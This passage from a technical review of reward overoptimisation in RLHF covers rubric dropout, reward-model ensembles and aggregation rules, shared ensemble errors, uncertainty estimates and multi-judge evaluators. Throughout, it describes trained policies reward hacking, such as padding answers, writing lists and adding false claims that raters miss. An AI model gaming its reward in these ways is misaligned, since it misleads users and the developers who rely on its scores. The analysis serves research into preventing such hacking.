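Leaving criteria out at random helps less when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria both reward clear organisation and each is independently left out 50% of the time, both are missing only 25% of the time. Leaving them out together raises this to 50%, and this version worked better in all the settings tested. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between replies did worse than changing nothing, perhaps because it concentrated training on criteria that the policy was already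 exploiting.

### Following the rubric to the letter

Even a perfect judge would reward only what the rubric covers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this by comparing answers from the medical policy trained on the strong judge with answers from the original model. The three leading models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it.

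On a seven-point scale, the judges without the rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. The fall in correctness is harder to defend than the fall in conciseness, since one could argue that patients need complete answers and that these judges gave brevity too much weight. However, the judges are all language models, and the team had only enough computing power to run each training setup once.

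The rubrics' weighting may explain this. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% to errors or content it should avoid. It's easier to list the points a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. A policy can meet most of these criteria by writing more, and as the trained policy's answers grew longer, they also contained more false claims. The same length bias arose here without a reward model trained on human preferences.

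*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in rubrics before training starts. This could complement methods that act during training, such as dropout. But repairing a rubric depends on anticipating its weaknesses, and many of the habits in the Dynalize study appeared only after training had started.

The imbalance in rubrics is a particular problem for conversations, because several qualities that span many turns depend mainly on something being absent. A conversation must avoid contradictions to be consistent, for example, and avoid drifting towards flattery to be honest. A typical rubric for the island trip would list the ferry times, the hotel and the museum, but an itinerary could mention all of them and still schedule the user's return on a ferry that doesn't run.

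## Ensembles of reward models

A habit such as opening with "Okay" or writing about galaxies may fool one reward model and leave another unimpressed. An ensemble tries to exploit this by combining the scores of several reward models, usually trained on the same preference data. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. The members of the ensemble make their mistakes on different replies.
2. A mistake therefore shows up as disagreement, because some members overrate the reply and others don't.
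3. If disagreement lowers the combined score, the policy has nothing left to exploit.

The conclusion depends on the reward models making different mistakes. A penalty on disagreement has no effect on a reply that every member overrates by the same amount.

### Rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three aggregation rules. If $K$ members give a reply the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the rules are

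$$R_{\text{mean}} = \mu, \qquad R_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \mu - \lambda\sigma^2.$$

With the mean, one member's error can still inflate the combined score. If one member of five overrates a reply by 10 points, the mean rises by 2, and a policy can learn to exploit the error. The minimum prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the reply. The variance rule is a compromise between the two, and the developer chooses its strength $\lambda$.

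Of the three, only the mean works without centred scores, because the members' free constants shift the mean by the same amount for every reply to a prompt.

The rules look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. Imagine an adversary who decides how much weight $q_i$ each member gets and wants the weighted average to be as low as possible. Equal weights are free, and moving away from them costs $b$ per nat of KL divergence. The combined score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

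$$R_b = \min_q \Big\{ \sum_i q_i r_i + b\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{equal weights}) \Big\}.$$

To solve this, define weights $q^*_i$ proportional to $e^{-r_i/b}$. The expression in braces then equals

$$b\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q^*) - b \log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_i e^{-r_i/b}\Big).$$

Only the first part depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q = q^*$. The combined score is therefore

$$R_b = -b \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/b}\big],$$

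where the expectation is the plain average over members.

When $b$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to move any weight, and the formula gives the mean. As $b$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the formula gives the minimum. Between these extremes, it expands into

$$R_b = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2b} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6b^2} - \cdots,$$

where $\kappa_3$, the third central moment, is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest. Dropping everything after the second term leaves the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2b)$. For normally distributed scores nothing is lost, because all the later terms are zero.

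Hahami and colleagues illustrate the formula with ten members, of which eight rate a suspicious reply highly and two don't. Suppose the eight score it 2 and the two score it −1. The mean is 1.4, the minimum is −1, and the sample variance (dividing by nine) is 1.6.

| $b$ | Exact formula | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −6.60 |

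At $b = 1$, the adversary puts 83% of the weight on the two sceptics. The variance rule is too lenient here because it leaves out the negative $\kappa_3$. At $b = 0.25$ the rule is too harsh. It gives −1.8, which is lower than any member's score, so no weighting of the ten members could produce it.

The variance rule can also lower a reply's reward when some members raise their scores and none lower theirs. If the eight members that score the reply at 2 raise their scores to 3 and the others stay at −1, the rule's result at $b = 0.25$ drops from −1.8 to −3.5. Under the exact formula, raising a score never lowers the reward.

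Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the later terms are hard to estimate from a handful of scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five members. They also warn that a single low score can dominate the exact formula when $b$ is small. That risk seems tolerable compared with −6.6, and a developer who wants strong pessimism is probably better off with the exact formula or the minimum.

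Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting $b$ equal to $\beta$, the weight on KL divergence in the policy's training objective, to avoid tuning $\lambda$. In earlier work, Coste and colleagues trained policies with $\beta = 0.01$, which would make $\lambda$ equal to 50, but they reported results with $\lambda = 0.1$. With $\lambda = 50$, the suspicious reply would score −78.6. Hahami and colleagues do say that $b$ and $\beta$ need not be equal, but then the developer has to tune $b$.

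The mathematics also does not establish that uncertainty should be penalized. The same paper derives a second formula from Bayesian reasoning, $+b\log\mathbb{E}[e^{r/b}]$, which raises the score of the suspicious reply to 1.79 at $b = 1$. Without an opponent, an uncertain reply is worth the risk. The argument for penalizing uncertainty is that a policy in training behaves somewhat like an opponent, because it moves towards whatever the reward model overrates.

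### Models that agree until selection begins

Eisenstein and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether reward models make errors on different inputs. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

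The 25 largest models were right on an average of 71.4% of held-out comparisons of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so a developer would have no reason to prefer one to another.

Their differences appeared when one of the models was used to pick the best of 64 summaries. The chosen summary scored 2.21 points above average on that model, 1.96 on models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 on models from other pretraining runs. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore disappeared when models from other runs scored the summary.

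Given 16 summaries, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked the same winner 40% of the time, and two from the same run did so 57% of the time. Random guessing would give 6%. Agreement fell further when the team trained a policy by reinforcement learning, particularly with a weak KL penalty. This is underspecification, meaning that the preference data determine how a reward model scores ordinary replies but not how it scores the unusual ones that reinforcement learning produces.

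When Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling reward model, the bad habits that followed were mostly different from the earlier ones. This suggests the same thing, although the training data had also changed.

An ensemble gains less from such differences when its members share more of their error. In the earlier example, quality and scoring error both have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the scorer picks the best of 16 replies.

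| Scorer | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|
| One model | 1.25 |
| Mean of five, errors independent | 1.61 |
| Mean of five, half the error variance shared | 1.40 |
| Mean of any number, half the error variance shared | at most 1.44 |
| Perfect scorer | 1.77 |

When ensemble members share half their error variance, going from five members to a thousand adds almost nothing. Coste and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a noticeable improvement from three members to four and very little from four to five.

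### Training policies on ensembles

Coste and colleagues adopted the 2022 setup for measuring overoptimisation, in which a large reward model supplies the gold reward. Their gold reward model had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 1.4 billion, and the reward models in the ensemble had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same 46,000 prompts, differing only in the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. To imitate disagreement between human labellers, they also ran the experiments with 25% of the labels flipped.

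With best-of-$n$ selection among up to 12,500 replies, the minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. For the main set of 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles improved the final gold reward over that of a single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and variance rules reduced it, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that it performed clearly worse.

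The team also measured how much the members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the variance rule. So the policy drifted towards replies the members disagreed on, and the variance rule largely prevented this. This is good evidence for the mechanism behind ensembles, at least when members make different mistakes.

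The experiment was also favourable to ensembles because it flipped labels at random, which doesn't make any particular kind of reply look better than it is. Human labellers who prefer long or flattering replies make those replies look better than they are, and every member of the ensemble learns the same preference. The models were tiny by current standards, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

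Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and reached a less optimistic conclusion. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the selected reply to an ordinary reply from the starting policy. All the selecting models are the largest size.

| Selected by | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
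| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying the fine-tuning seed, which is consistent with the measured disagreement. But the plain mean performed better than both cautious rules. Most of the benefit in this experiment came from averaging out errors, and penalizing disagreement added nothing.

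Findings on the mean may differ partly because the studies applied different amounts of selection. Taking the best of 64 replies moves at most about 3.2 nats from the original policy, while Coste and colleagues went to 8.4. A more cautious rule than the mean presumably matters more when the search covers enough replies to find ones that one member badly overrates.

Reinforcement learning searches further, and it eventually exploited the ensembles' errors too. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for the assistant's replies after the assistant was trained on the smallest reward models. Each ensemble's reward is the mean of its members' scores.

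| KL penalty | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

With the weakest penalty in the table, a single reward model produced a policy far worse than those trained with stronger penalties. The pretraining ensemble's score also fell, but later than the others. Larger reward models were more robust. These scores may still be too high, because the larger model that assigned them was trained on the same preference data as the small ones. PaLM 2, a Google model not trained on those data, detected more reward hacking when it compared the outputs.

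Even taking the minimum of the members' scores can only delay exploitation if the policy searches for long enough. Suppose each of five members overrates a bad reply one time in five, independently of the others. All five then overrate the same reply once in 3,125 cases, and one such reply is enough for the policy to exploit. This will almost never happen among 16 bad replies, but it should happen about four times among 12,500.

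### Errors that the members share

That calculation assumed independent errors, but real reward models share errors. Eisenstein and colleagues searched their trained policies for habits that were rare in the preference data and found several that the ensemble didn't prevent.

- Assistant replies turned into lists. The share with a list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%.
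- Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length, and the longest passage copied from the source document doubled too.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a summary that makes few specific claims makes few false ones.

The members in these tests came from pretraining runs with different random seeds, which made this the most diverse kind of ensemble in the study. But the members still had the same architecture, pretraining text, and preference labels, which don't depend on the seed.

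The paper's explanation is that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies, but badly far from the training data. Suppose five members have learned from answers of up to 200 words that each additional 100 words adds 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 or 1.10 points. For an answer of 1,000 words, the mean is 10 and the variance is 0.625, so a variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ subtracts only about 0.3 points. The members disagree more about long answers than about short ones, but their shared error grows much faster at first, so the penalized score keeps rising until the answer reaches 16,000 words.

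The lists are a less clear case than the paper implies. Only three of the five members, when used alone, led to policies that wrote lists about half the time. The ensemble in that test averaged its members' rewards, so taking the minimum or penalizing disagreement more strongly might have produced fewer lists. The doubling of summary length is harder to attribute to averaging, because length also grew substantially with the individual members.

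Some members came to reward lists even though preferred and rejected replies contained them about equally often. A developer who checks the preference data for biases could miss this.

### Cheaper ways to get several opinions

Five full reward models take about five times as much computing to train and run as one. Pretraining each model separately takes far more, and hardly anyone could afford to pretrain a large current model five times to score replies. The models in most practical ensembles therefore share nearly all their weights.

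The option that takes the least compute keeps one pretrained network frozen and trains several small scoring layers, or heads, on its internal representation $z$ of the conversation and reply. The heads can't simply be linear. Training a linear head on preference pairs is logistic regression, which has a single best solution under the usual penalty on large weights. Linear heads trained to that solution on the same data therefore give identical scores, whatever their seeds.

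*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, therefore uses small neural networks as heads. It also adds a term to the loss that keeps each head's parameters $\theta^{(k)}$ close to their own random starting values:

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\,\big\|\theta^{(k)} - \theta^{(k)}_{\text{init}}\big\|^2,$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters in a head and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of this term. Where the data have little influence on the scores, the heads keep some of their initial differences. The loss also includes the centring term from Eisenstein and colleagues, because free constants would otherwise look like disagreement.

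Low-rank adapters allow more variety within an ensemble because each member gets its own adapters and can form a different representation of the same reply. An adapter is a small trainable addition to a frozen layer, built as the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the layer. Each member still has to process every reply separately.

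Dropout needs only one trained network. It runs the network several times, each time with a different random part switched off, and treats the scores as if they came from different ensemble members. In the version that *RewardUQ* tests, the random part lies just before the last layer, so the runs share most of their computation.

A Bayesian linear head does without members. It estimates how uncertain the score is from the training pairs themselves:

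$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum_{\text{pairs}} (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top + \lambda I.$$

The matrix $H$ records how preferred and rejected replies differed. If a reply's representation points in a direction in which the training pairs hardly ever differed, $u$ is large, because the head was trained on almost no evidence about that direction.

In weight averaging, developers train several reward models from the same starting point and average their parameters into one model, which takes no more compute to run than a single member. The merged model's score is exactly the mean of the members' scores if the members are linear heads on a frozen network, but only approximates it if they are whole networks. In either case, as Hahami and colleagues note, averaging discards the information about disagreement. The merged model returns one score, so developers can't calculate a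 minimum or variance across members, although averaging may already have removed some individual errors. The same applies when developers train several expert sub-networks and merge them into one.

### How well disagreement identifies mistakes

A penalty on disagreement is useful only if the scores are less reliable where disagreement is high. *RewardUQ* tests this on fixed sets of preferences. Each method gives a reply a score and a margin of uncertainty. If the ranges for two replies don't overlap, the method counts as confident about which is better. With $T$ correct and $F$ incorrect rankings, of which $T_c$ and $F_c$ are confident, the main measure is

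$$\frac{T_c}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{F_c}{F + 0.2T}.$$

Suppose a method ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly. If it is confident in 60 of the correct rankings and 5 of the 20 incorrect ones, it scores 0.58. If it is confident in all 100 rankings, it scores 0.40, although its rankings are just as accurate.

The researchers trained small neural heads, adapters, dropout models and Bayesian heads on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The Bayesian head did best in most settings, but the small neural heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with a frozen network did much better when that network was already a good reward model, in this case one trained on about 26 million preference pairs. When the starting model was an ordinary language model, adapters and dropout did better.

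Larger models brought diminishing returns on this measure, which the researchers attributed to overconfidence. A stronger reward model makes fewer mistakes, but it may be more confident in the ones it still makes, which would make them particularly useful for a policy to exploit.

The reported calibration of the uncertainty ranges is less informative. Errors were below 0.01, but this measure penalises only ranges that are too narrow, so a method that gave every pair the widest possible range, from certainly worse to certainly better, would have zero error.

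In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a single network to predict a range of ratings for each reply, with the middle of the predicted distribution as the score. They then adjust the width of the range on held-out data until it contains the true rating 90% of the time. To test the method, they took the half of the test replies with the most certain predictions and measured how much of the variation in those replies' ratings the scores explained.

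| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble of separately trained models | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The ensemble did only slightly better than picking replies at random, although its squared error on HelpSteer was 29% lower. The methods also differ in how well they predict ratings, so the table doesn't isolate the quality of their uncertainty estimates. But it does suggest that disagreement between a few models is a fairly crude measure of uncertainty.

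Pan and colleagues also propose a way to use the ranges in GRPO. In their example, a user asks for a brief tip. A concise answer scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the average of the four answers is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the concise answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. Their formula shrinks the advantage of uncertain replies:

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma_i^2} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}.$$

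Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the estimated error variance of reply $i$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the four scores minus the average error variance. The paper doesn't give these values for its example. Suppose the error variance is 100 for the padded answer and 4 for each of the others. The variance of the four scores is about 44, so $s^2$ is about 16. The padded answer's advantage drops to +0.38, which is an improvement, but the concise answer's becomes −0.20. Training still discourages this good answer because the unreliable score of 20 still raises the average it is compared with. If the padded answer's error variance were above roughly 164, $s^2$ would be almost zero, and all four replies would have almost no effect on training.

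Pan and colleagues claim that their method reduces reward hacking, but they leave policy training to future work. The 90% coverage guarantee holds only for replies that resemble the held-out data, and a policy moves away from such replies as it trains. *RewardUQ* also leaves out policy training, to study the uncertainty estimates on their own. So neither paper shows that better uncertainty estimates on fixed data make a reward model harder to exploit.

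### Ten members with one blind spot

For qualities that span many turns, no aggregation rule can recover information that the ensemble's members never received. Ten reward models that each see only the seventh reply of the island conversation will all miss the contradiction about the Sunday ferry. Heads on a shared frozen network will also miss it if the network's representation of the conversation doesn't encode it.

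Habits across many conversations are out of reach too, because the combined score is still a score for one output at a time.

Members that read the whole conversation could in principle do better. But if they all learned from final-turn pairs, none of them ever received a label on the earlier turns. Suppose an assistant has gradually talked itself into calling a weak business plan excellent. Its last reply is warm, well written and consistent with the turn before, and all ten members score it 2. The mean and the minimum are both 2, and the variance is zero. The exact formula gives

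$$-b\log\big(e^{-2/b}\big) = 2$$

for every value of $b$. More pessimism doesn't help, because there is no disagreement for it to act on.

The claim that ten real members would agree in this way is an inference from indirect evidence. The closest evidence comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, whose assistant task was to write the next message in an unfinished conversation. Several members trained on preference pairs for this task came to reward lists, and the policy trained against the ensemble learned to write them. But a list is visible in a single reply, and the experiment didn't cover contradictions between distant turns or slow shifts of opinion.

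There is also an argument against the inference, which is that models could differ in how they judge whatever the labels leave out. For example, an ensemble might consist of linear heads on a frozen network, where some direction in the representation reflects the quality of the earlier turns. Final-turn pairs never differ in that direction, so fitting them doesn't change the heads' weights along it. If each head's weights are kept close to their own random starting values, the heads will disagree about the earlier turns, which will warn a developer who compares two whole conversations. A Bayesian head would report high uncertainty for the same reason. But the more common penalty pulls all weights towards zero, including those along that direction, so the heads will all ignore the earlier turns and won't disagree about them.

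The warning would appear only in comparisons between different histories. When the candidates are replies to the same history, as in ordinary GRPO, the part of each score that comes from the earlier turns cancels. Fully fine-tuned large networks may also behave differently from linear heads, because the networks share a pretrained model's assumptions about what a good conversation looks like.

Researchers could test this directly with fairly little effort. They could train ten members on final-turn pairs, then have them score pairs of complete conversations in which one conversation has a known fault in an early turn and a flawless ending. If the members tend to score the faulty conversation higher but disagree about it, a cautious rule can still help. If they all score it higher, the ensemble needs members with different training data. If one member had learned from whole-conversation labels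 and scored the business-plan conversation −1, the minimum would fall to −1 and the exact formula at $b = 0.25$ would give −0.42, even with the other nine still at 2.

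## Combining several models with several dimensions

A reward model trained on whole-conversation labels may disagree with nine trained on final-turn pairs because it has learned to measure something different, and averaging all ten scores would hide this. The same problem arises whenever a table of scores mixes several models, dimensions or raters.

If a conversation has two scores, 3 and 1, their mean and variance are both 2, but what a developer should do depends on where the scores came from.

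- **Two copies of one reward model.** At least one of them is wrong, so the developer doesn't know how good the conversation is. Caution makes sense, for example by using the lower score.
- **Two dimensions**, such as helpfulness and consistency. Both scores can be right. The developer has to decide how much each quality matters, which calls for weights.
- **Two raters.** They may want different things from an assistant, or may have understood the request differently. The developer can keep both scores, because their average may describe nobody's opinion.

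More training labels should make the copies of the reward model agree more closely. They won't remove differences between scores on different dimensions, and asking more people only measures their disagreement more precisely.

Annotators often disagree both about individual qualities and about how much weight to give each one. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, asked three annotators to compare pairs of texts. They agreed more often about individual qualities, such as readability and logic, than about which text was better overall. Annotators who scored the individual qualities first worked about 10% more slowly, but agreed on the overall winner about 5 percentage points more often. So the annotators probably disagreed in part about how to weigh the qualities.

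Raters also make mistakes, especially when judging qualities that span many turns. If three of five raters have forgotten what the assistant said about the Sunday ferry by the time they read the seventh reply, they will miss that the reply contradicts it. The two who object are right, and keeping the 60–40 split would preserve the other three's mistake. Showing all five raters the two conflicting replies would help, since a rater who sees the contradiction and still doesn't mind has a different standard.

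### Why the order of combination matters

Three copies of a reward model score two conversations about the island weekend. In conversation A, the assistant gives a detailed itinerary that includes the impossible Sunday ferry. In conversation B, it gives a vaguer plan and tells the user to check the ferry times.

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpfulness | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
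| A, consistency | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B, helpfulness | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B, consistency | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When every step is an average or a weighted sum, combining across models first gives the same result as combining across dimensions first. The order matters once a rule includes a variance penalty or a minimum. The next table uses a penalty of half the variance.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
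|---|---|---|---|
| Add the dimensions within each copy, then average and penalise variance | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Average and penalise variance within each dimension, then add | 4 | 3 | A |
| Average each dimension, then take the weaker one | 1 | 2 | B |
| Take the weaker dimension within each copy, then average | 1 | 1.33 | B |

Adding the dimensions first makes B's uncertainty disappear, because the copies disagree about helpfulness and consistency in exactly opposite ways:

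$$\mathrm{Var}(h+c) = \mathrm{Var}(h) + \mathrm{Var}(c) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(h,c) = 1 + 1 - 2 = 0.$$

This order assumes that only the total matters and that one of the copies is right about both dimensions. B's total is then 4, whichever copy is right. It also assumes that the weights are correct. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on consistency, the three copies give B totals of 2.0, 2.6 and 1.4, so B's total is uncertain again.

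Penalising each dimension separately allows for the possibility that copy 3 is right about helpfulness and copy 2 is right about consistency. B would then score 1 on both, for a total of 2. But the total could equally be 6, and separate penalties count the uncertainty in each dimension in full even when the errors tend to cancel. Penalising separately is the safer choice if the developer may change the weights later.

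Judging by the weaker dimension assumes that strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. That fits the island trip, since a detailed itinerary doesn't help much if the traveller is stuck at the harbour. But B's score of 2 doesn't account for uncertainty. Copies 2 and 3 each give B a 1, but on different dimensions, so taking the weaker dimension within each copy lowers B to 1.33. Penalising the variance in each dimension before taking the weaker one gives B 1.5 and A 1. B still wins, but it would lose if the penalty were more than the full variance.

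If three people had given these scores, we could still apply every rule, but the variance penalty would lower B's combined score merely because they disagreed about B.

### One evaluator from five judges

*Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) combines five judges and ten dimensions to evaluate complete conversations. The judges are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Grok-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A smaller model, MTDEval, learns from their choices, so a developer doesn't have to run all five on every new conversation.

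The training set has about 11,000 pairs of conversations with 2 to 10 turns, which the team translated from Chinese. To limit length bias, the replies in a pair differ by no more than ten words. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and chose A, B or "fair" on each dimension and overall. The team kept only pairs on which all five judges gave the same answers in both orders, which probably removed many close cases.

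In the paper's examples, both conversations in a pair contain the same user messages, so the pair can't show how a reply changes what the user says next. The exchanges can also be odd, contradictory or repetitive. In one test pair, a user asks what time it is. One assistant answers 2:50 a.m., and the other explains that it has no real-time information, but in both conversations the user replies that it's very late.

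MTDEval adds a small trainable network to a frozen 8-billion-parameter reward model. If $f$ is its score and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that B is better is

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{f(B)-f(A)}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Training also estimates how reliable each judge is. Let $r_j$ be 1 if judge $j$ chooses B and 0 if it chooses A. The judge chooses B with probability $\alpha_j$ when B is better, and A with probability $\beta_j$ when A is better. The likelihood of all the choices on one pair is then

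$$P\prod_j \alpha_j^{r_j}(1-\alpha_j)^{1-r_j} + (1-P)\prod_j \beta_j^{1-r_j}(1-\beta_j)^{r_j}.$$

"Fair" votes do not affect the result. The formula assumes that every pair has one true winner and that the judges err independently. If each judge is right 80% of the time, and four choose B while one chooses A, the odds in favour of B are $(0.8/0.2)^3$, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of about 98% that B is better. That is too confident if the judges share a bias, and it is the wrong kind of answer if the dissenting judge applies a different but reasonable standard.

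Tang and colleagues tested the dimensions on 300 pairs of everyday conversations, taking the majority vote of five language researchers as the correct answer. The table shows how often each model matched that vote.

| Dimension | MTDEval | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.3% | 85.7% |
| Logicality | 68.3% | 79.7% |
| Relevance | 67.7% | 85.7% |
| Interactivity | 52.3% | 59.0% |
| Informativeness | 74.7% | 67.7% |
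| Creativity | 74.7% | 67.7% |
| Personalisation | 75.7% | 63.0% |
| Emotionality | 66.3% | 54.0% |
| Conversationality | 79.0% | 58.7% |
| Safety | 97.7% | 92.0% |
| Average | 72.9% | 71.3% |

MTDEval's average is slightly higher than GPT-4o's, but it was more than 11 points behind on both accuracy and logicality, the dimensions under which the judges' instructions placed contradictions. Its lead comes mostly from tone and style, where some good results may be easy to get. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small general model, matched the majority on only 29% of pairs for accuracy but 75% for personalisation, perhaps because one personalisation answer was so common that a model could do well by nearly always giving it.

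On two consumer graphics cards, MTDEval took 0.10 seconds to rate a conversation and 0.19 seconds to compare two, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted as a judge, took 0.41 and 0.76 seconds. MTDEval is faster because it processes the conversation once and outputs a number, whereas a prompted judge has to generate a written answer. The five large judges need to run only once, to label the training data.

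That speed would be useful in policy training, but Tang and colleagues tested MTDEval only as an evaluator. It also returns one score in place of five opinions, so a cautious aggregation rule would have no disagreement to use. MTDEval doesn't combine dimensions either, since the team trained one model for the ten dimensions and a separate one for the overall score.

### Six experts for role-play

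Quan's older system does combine the dimensions into a reward. It first sorts prompts into five categories, then uses a separate set of experts for each. The role-play experts cover six capabilities:

- personality and emotional investment
- conversational sense
- empathy
- expression of the relationship between the characters
- expression of the character's individual traits
- richness of content

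Each expert is a low-rank adapter on the same 1.8-billion-parameter reward model, trained on judgments that Baidu's Ernie Bot made about one capability. A small network learns from people's overall rankings to combine the experts' internal representations into a single score. Unlike a weighted sum, this network could learn, for example, to give empathy little weight when the assistant has fallen out of character.

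The role-play model agreed with people's rankings on 56% of test pairs before the experts were added, and the combined model agreed on 68%. Individual experts reached 80–86% on their own capabilities, but those tests used Ernie Bot's labels and left out pairs where its answer changed with the order of the replies.

Quan also optimised policies against the combined score, and compared it with ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their seeds. These ensembles combined their members' scores using the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. A larger reward model supplied the gold reward. In best-of-$n$ selection beyond about 8,000 samples, the seed ensembles showed overoptimisation to varying degrees, while the combined experts remained stable up to 60,000.

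This suggests that giving ensemble members different roles can help more than varying their seeds. But the experts were also trained on thousands of capability judgments that the ensembles did not have, which could explain the advantage. The gold reward model was trained on the same task data as the experts, so it may share some of their errors. Because the models were so small, the result is mainly of historical interest.

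The design also can't distinguish a trade-off from uncertainty, because each capability has only one expert. A low empathy score may mean that the reply was cold or that the expert's score was wrong. The role-play conversations averaged 5.3 turns, but people ranked only replies to the last message, so the experts had no labels for the quality of the earlier turns.

### Discounting two sources of uncertainty

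Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures uncertainty in the model and disagreement between raters separately. An agent in situation $s$ scores each possible action $a$ as

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of five estimates of the action's long-term value, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of three annotators' rewards. With the paper's settings ($\lambda = 2$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$), the denominator is $1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h$.

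The experiments used simulated robots and small grid worlds, not language models. Some grid squares were traps that gave a reward of 4 but counted against the true goal.

| What the agent discounts for | Trap visits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.2 |
| Rater disagreement only | 9 |
| Disagreement between value estimates only | 4 |
| Both | 0 ± 1 |

Estimating both kinds of uncertainty without discounting for them still left 13.5 visits, so the benefit came from acting on the estimates.

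The annotators were programs, however, and one of them was five times as noisy on trap squares as elsewhere, so their disagreement pointed to the traps by design. The fully discounting agent also had an average final true return of −4.0. An agent would get exactly that by wandering for all 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, and never reaching the goal, which is worth 10. Singha reports that the agent did learn to reach the goal, but given this return, it may have avoided the traps partly by wandering instead of reaching the goal.

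The formula works only for positive scores, so it would need changes before anyone used it on conversations. A reply with a mean of −2 and no uncertainty scores −2, while a reply with the same mean and a total uncertainty of 1 scores −1, so uncertainty raises the score instead of lowering it. With centred reward models, about half of all scores are negative.

It also treats both sources the same way, though it measures them separately. If people rate a joke 3 on average with a standard deviation of 1, the joke scores 1.5, below a bland reply that everyone rates 2. Lowering the score for disagreement makes sense if the raters are guessing at a fact, but if they have different senses of humour, a policy trained on this score would learn to give bland replies.

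### Matching the share of raters

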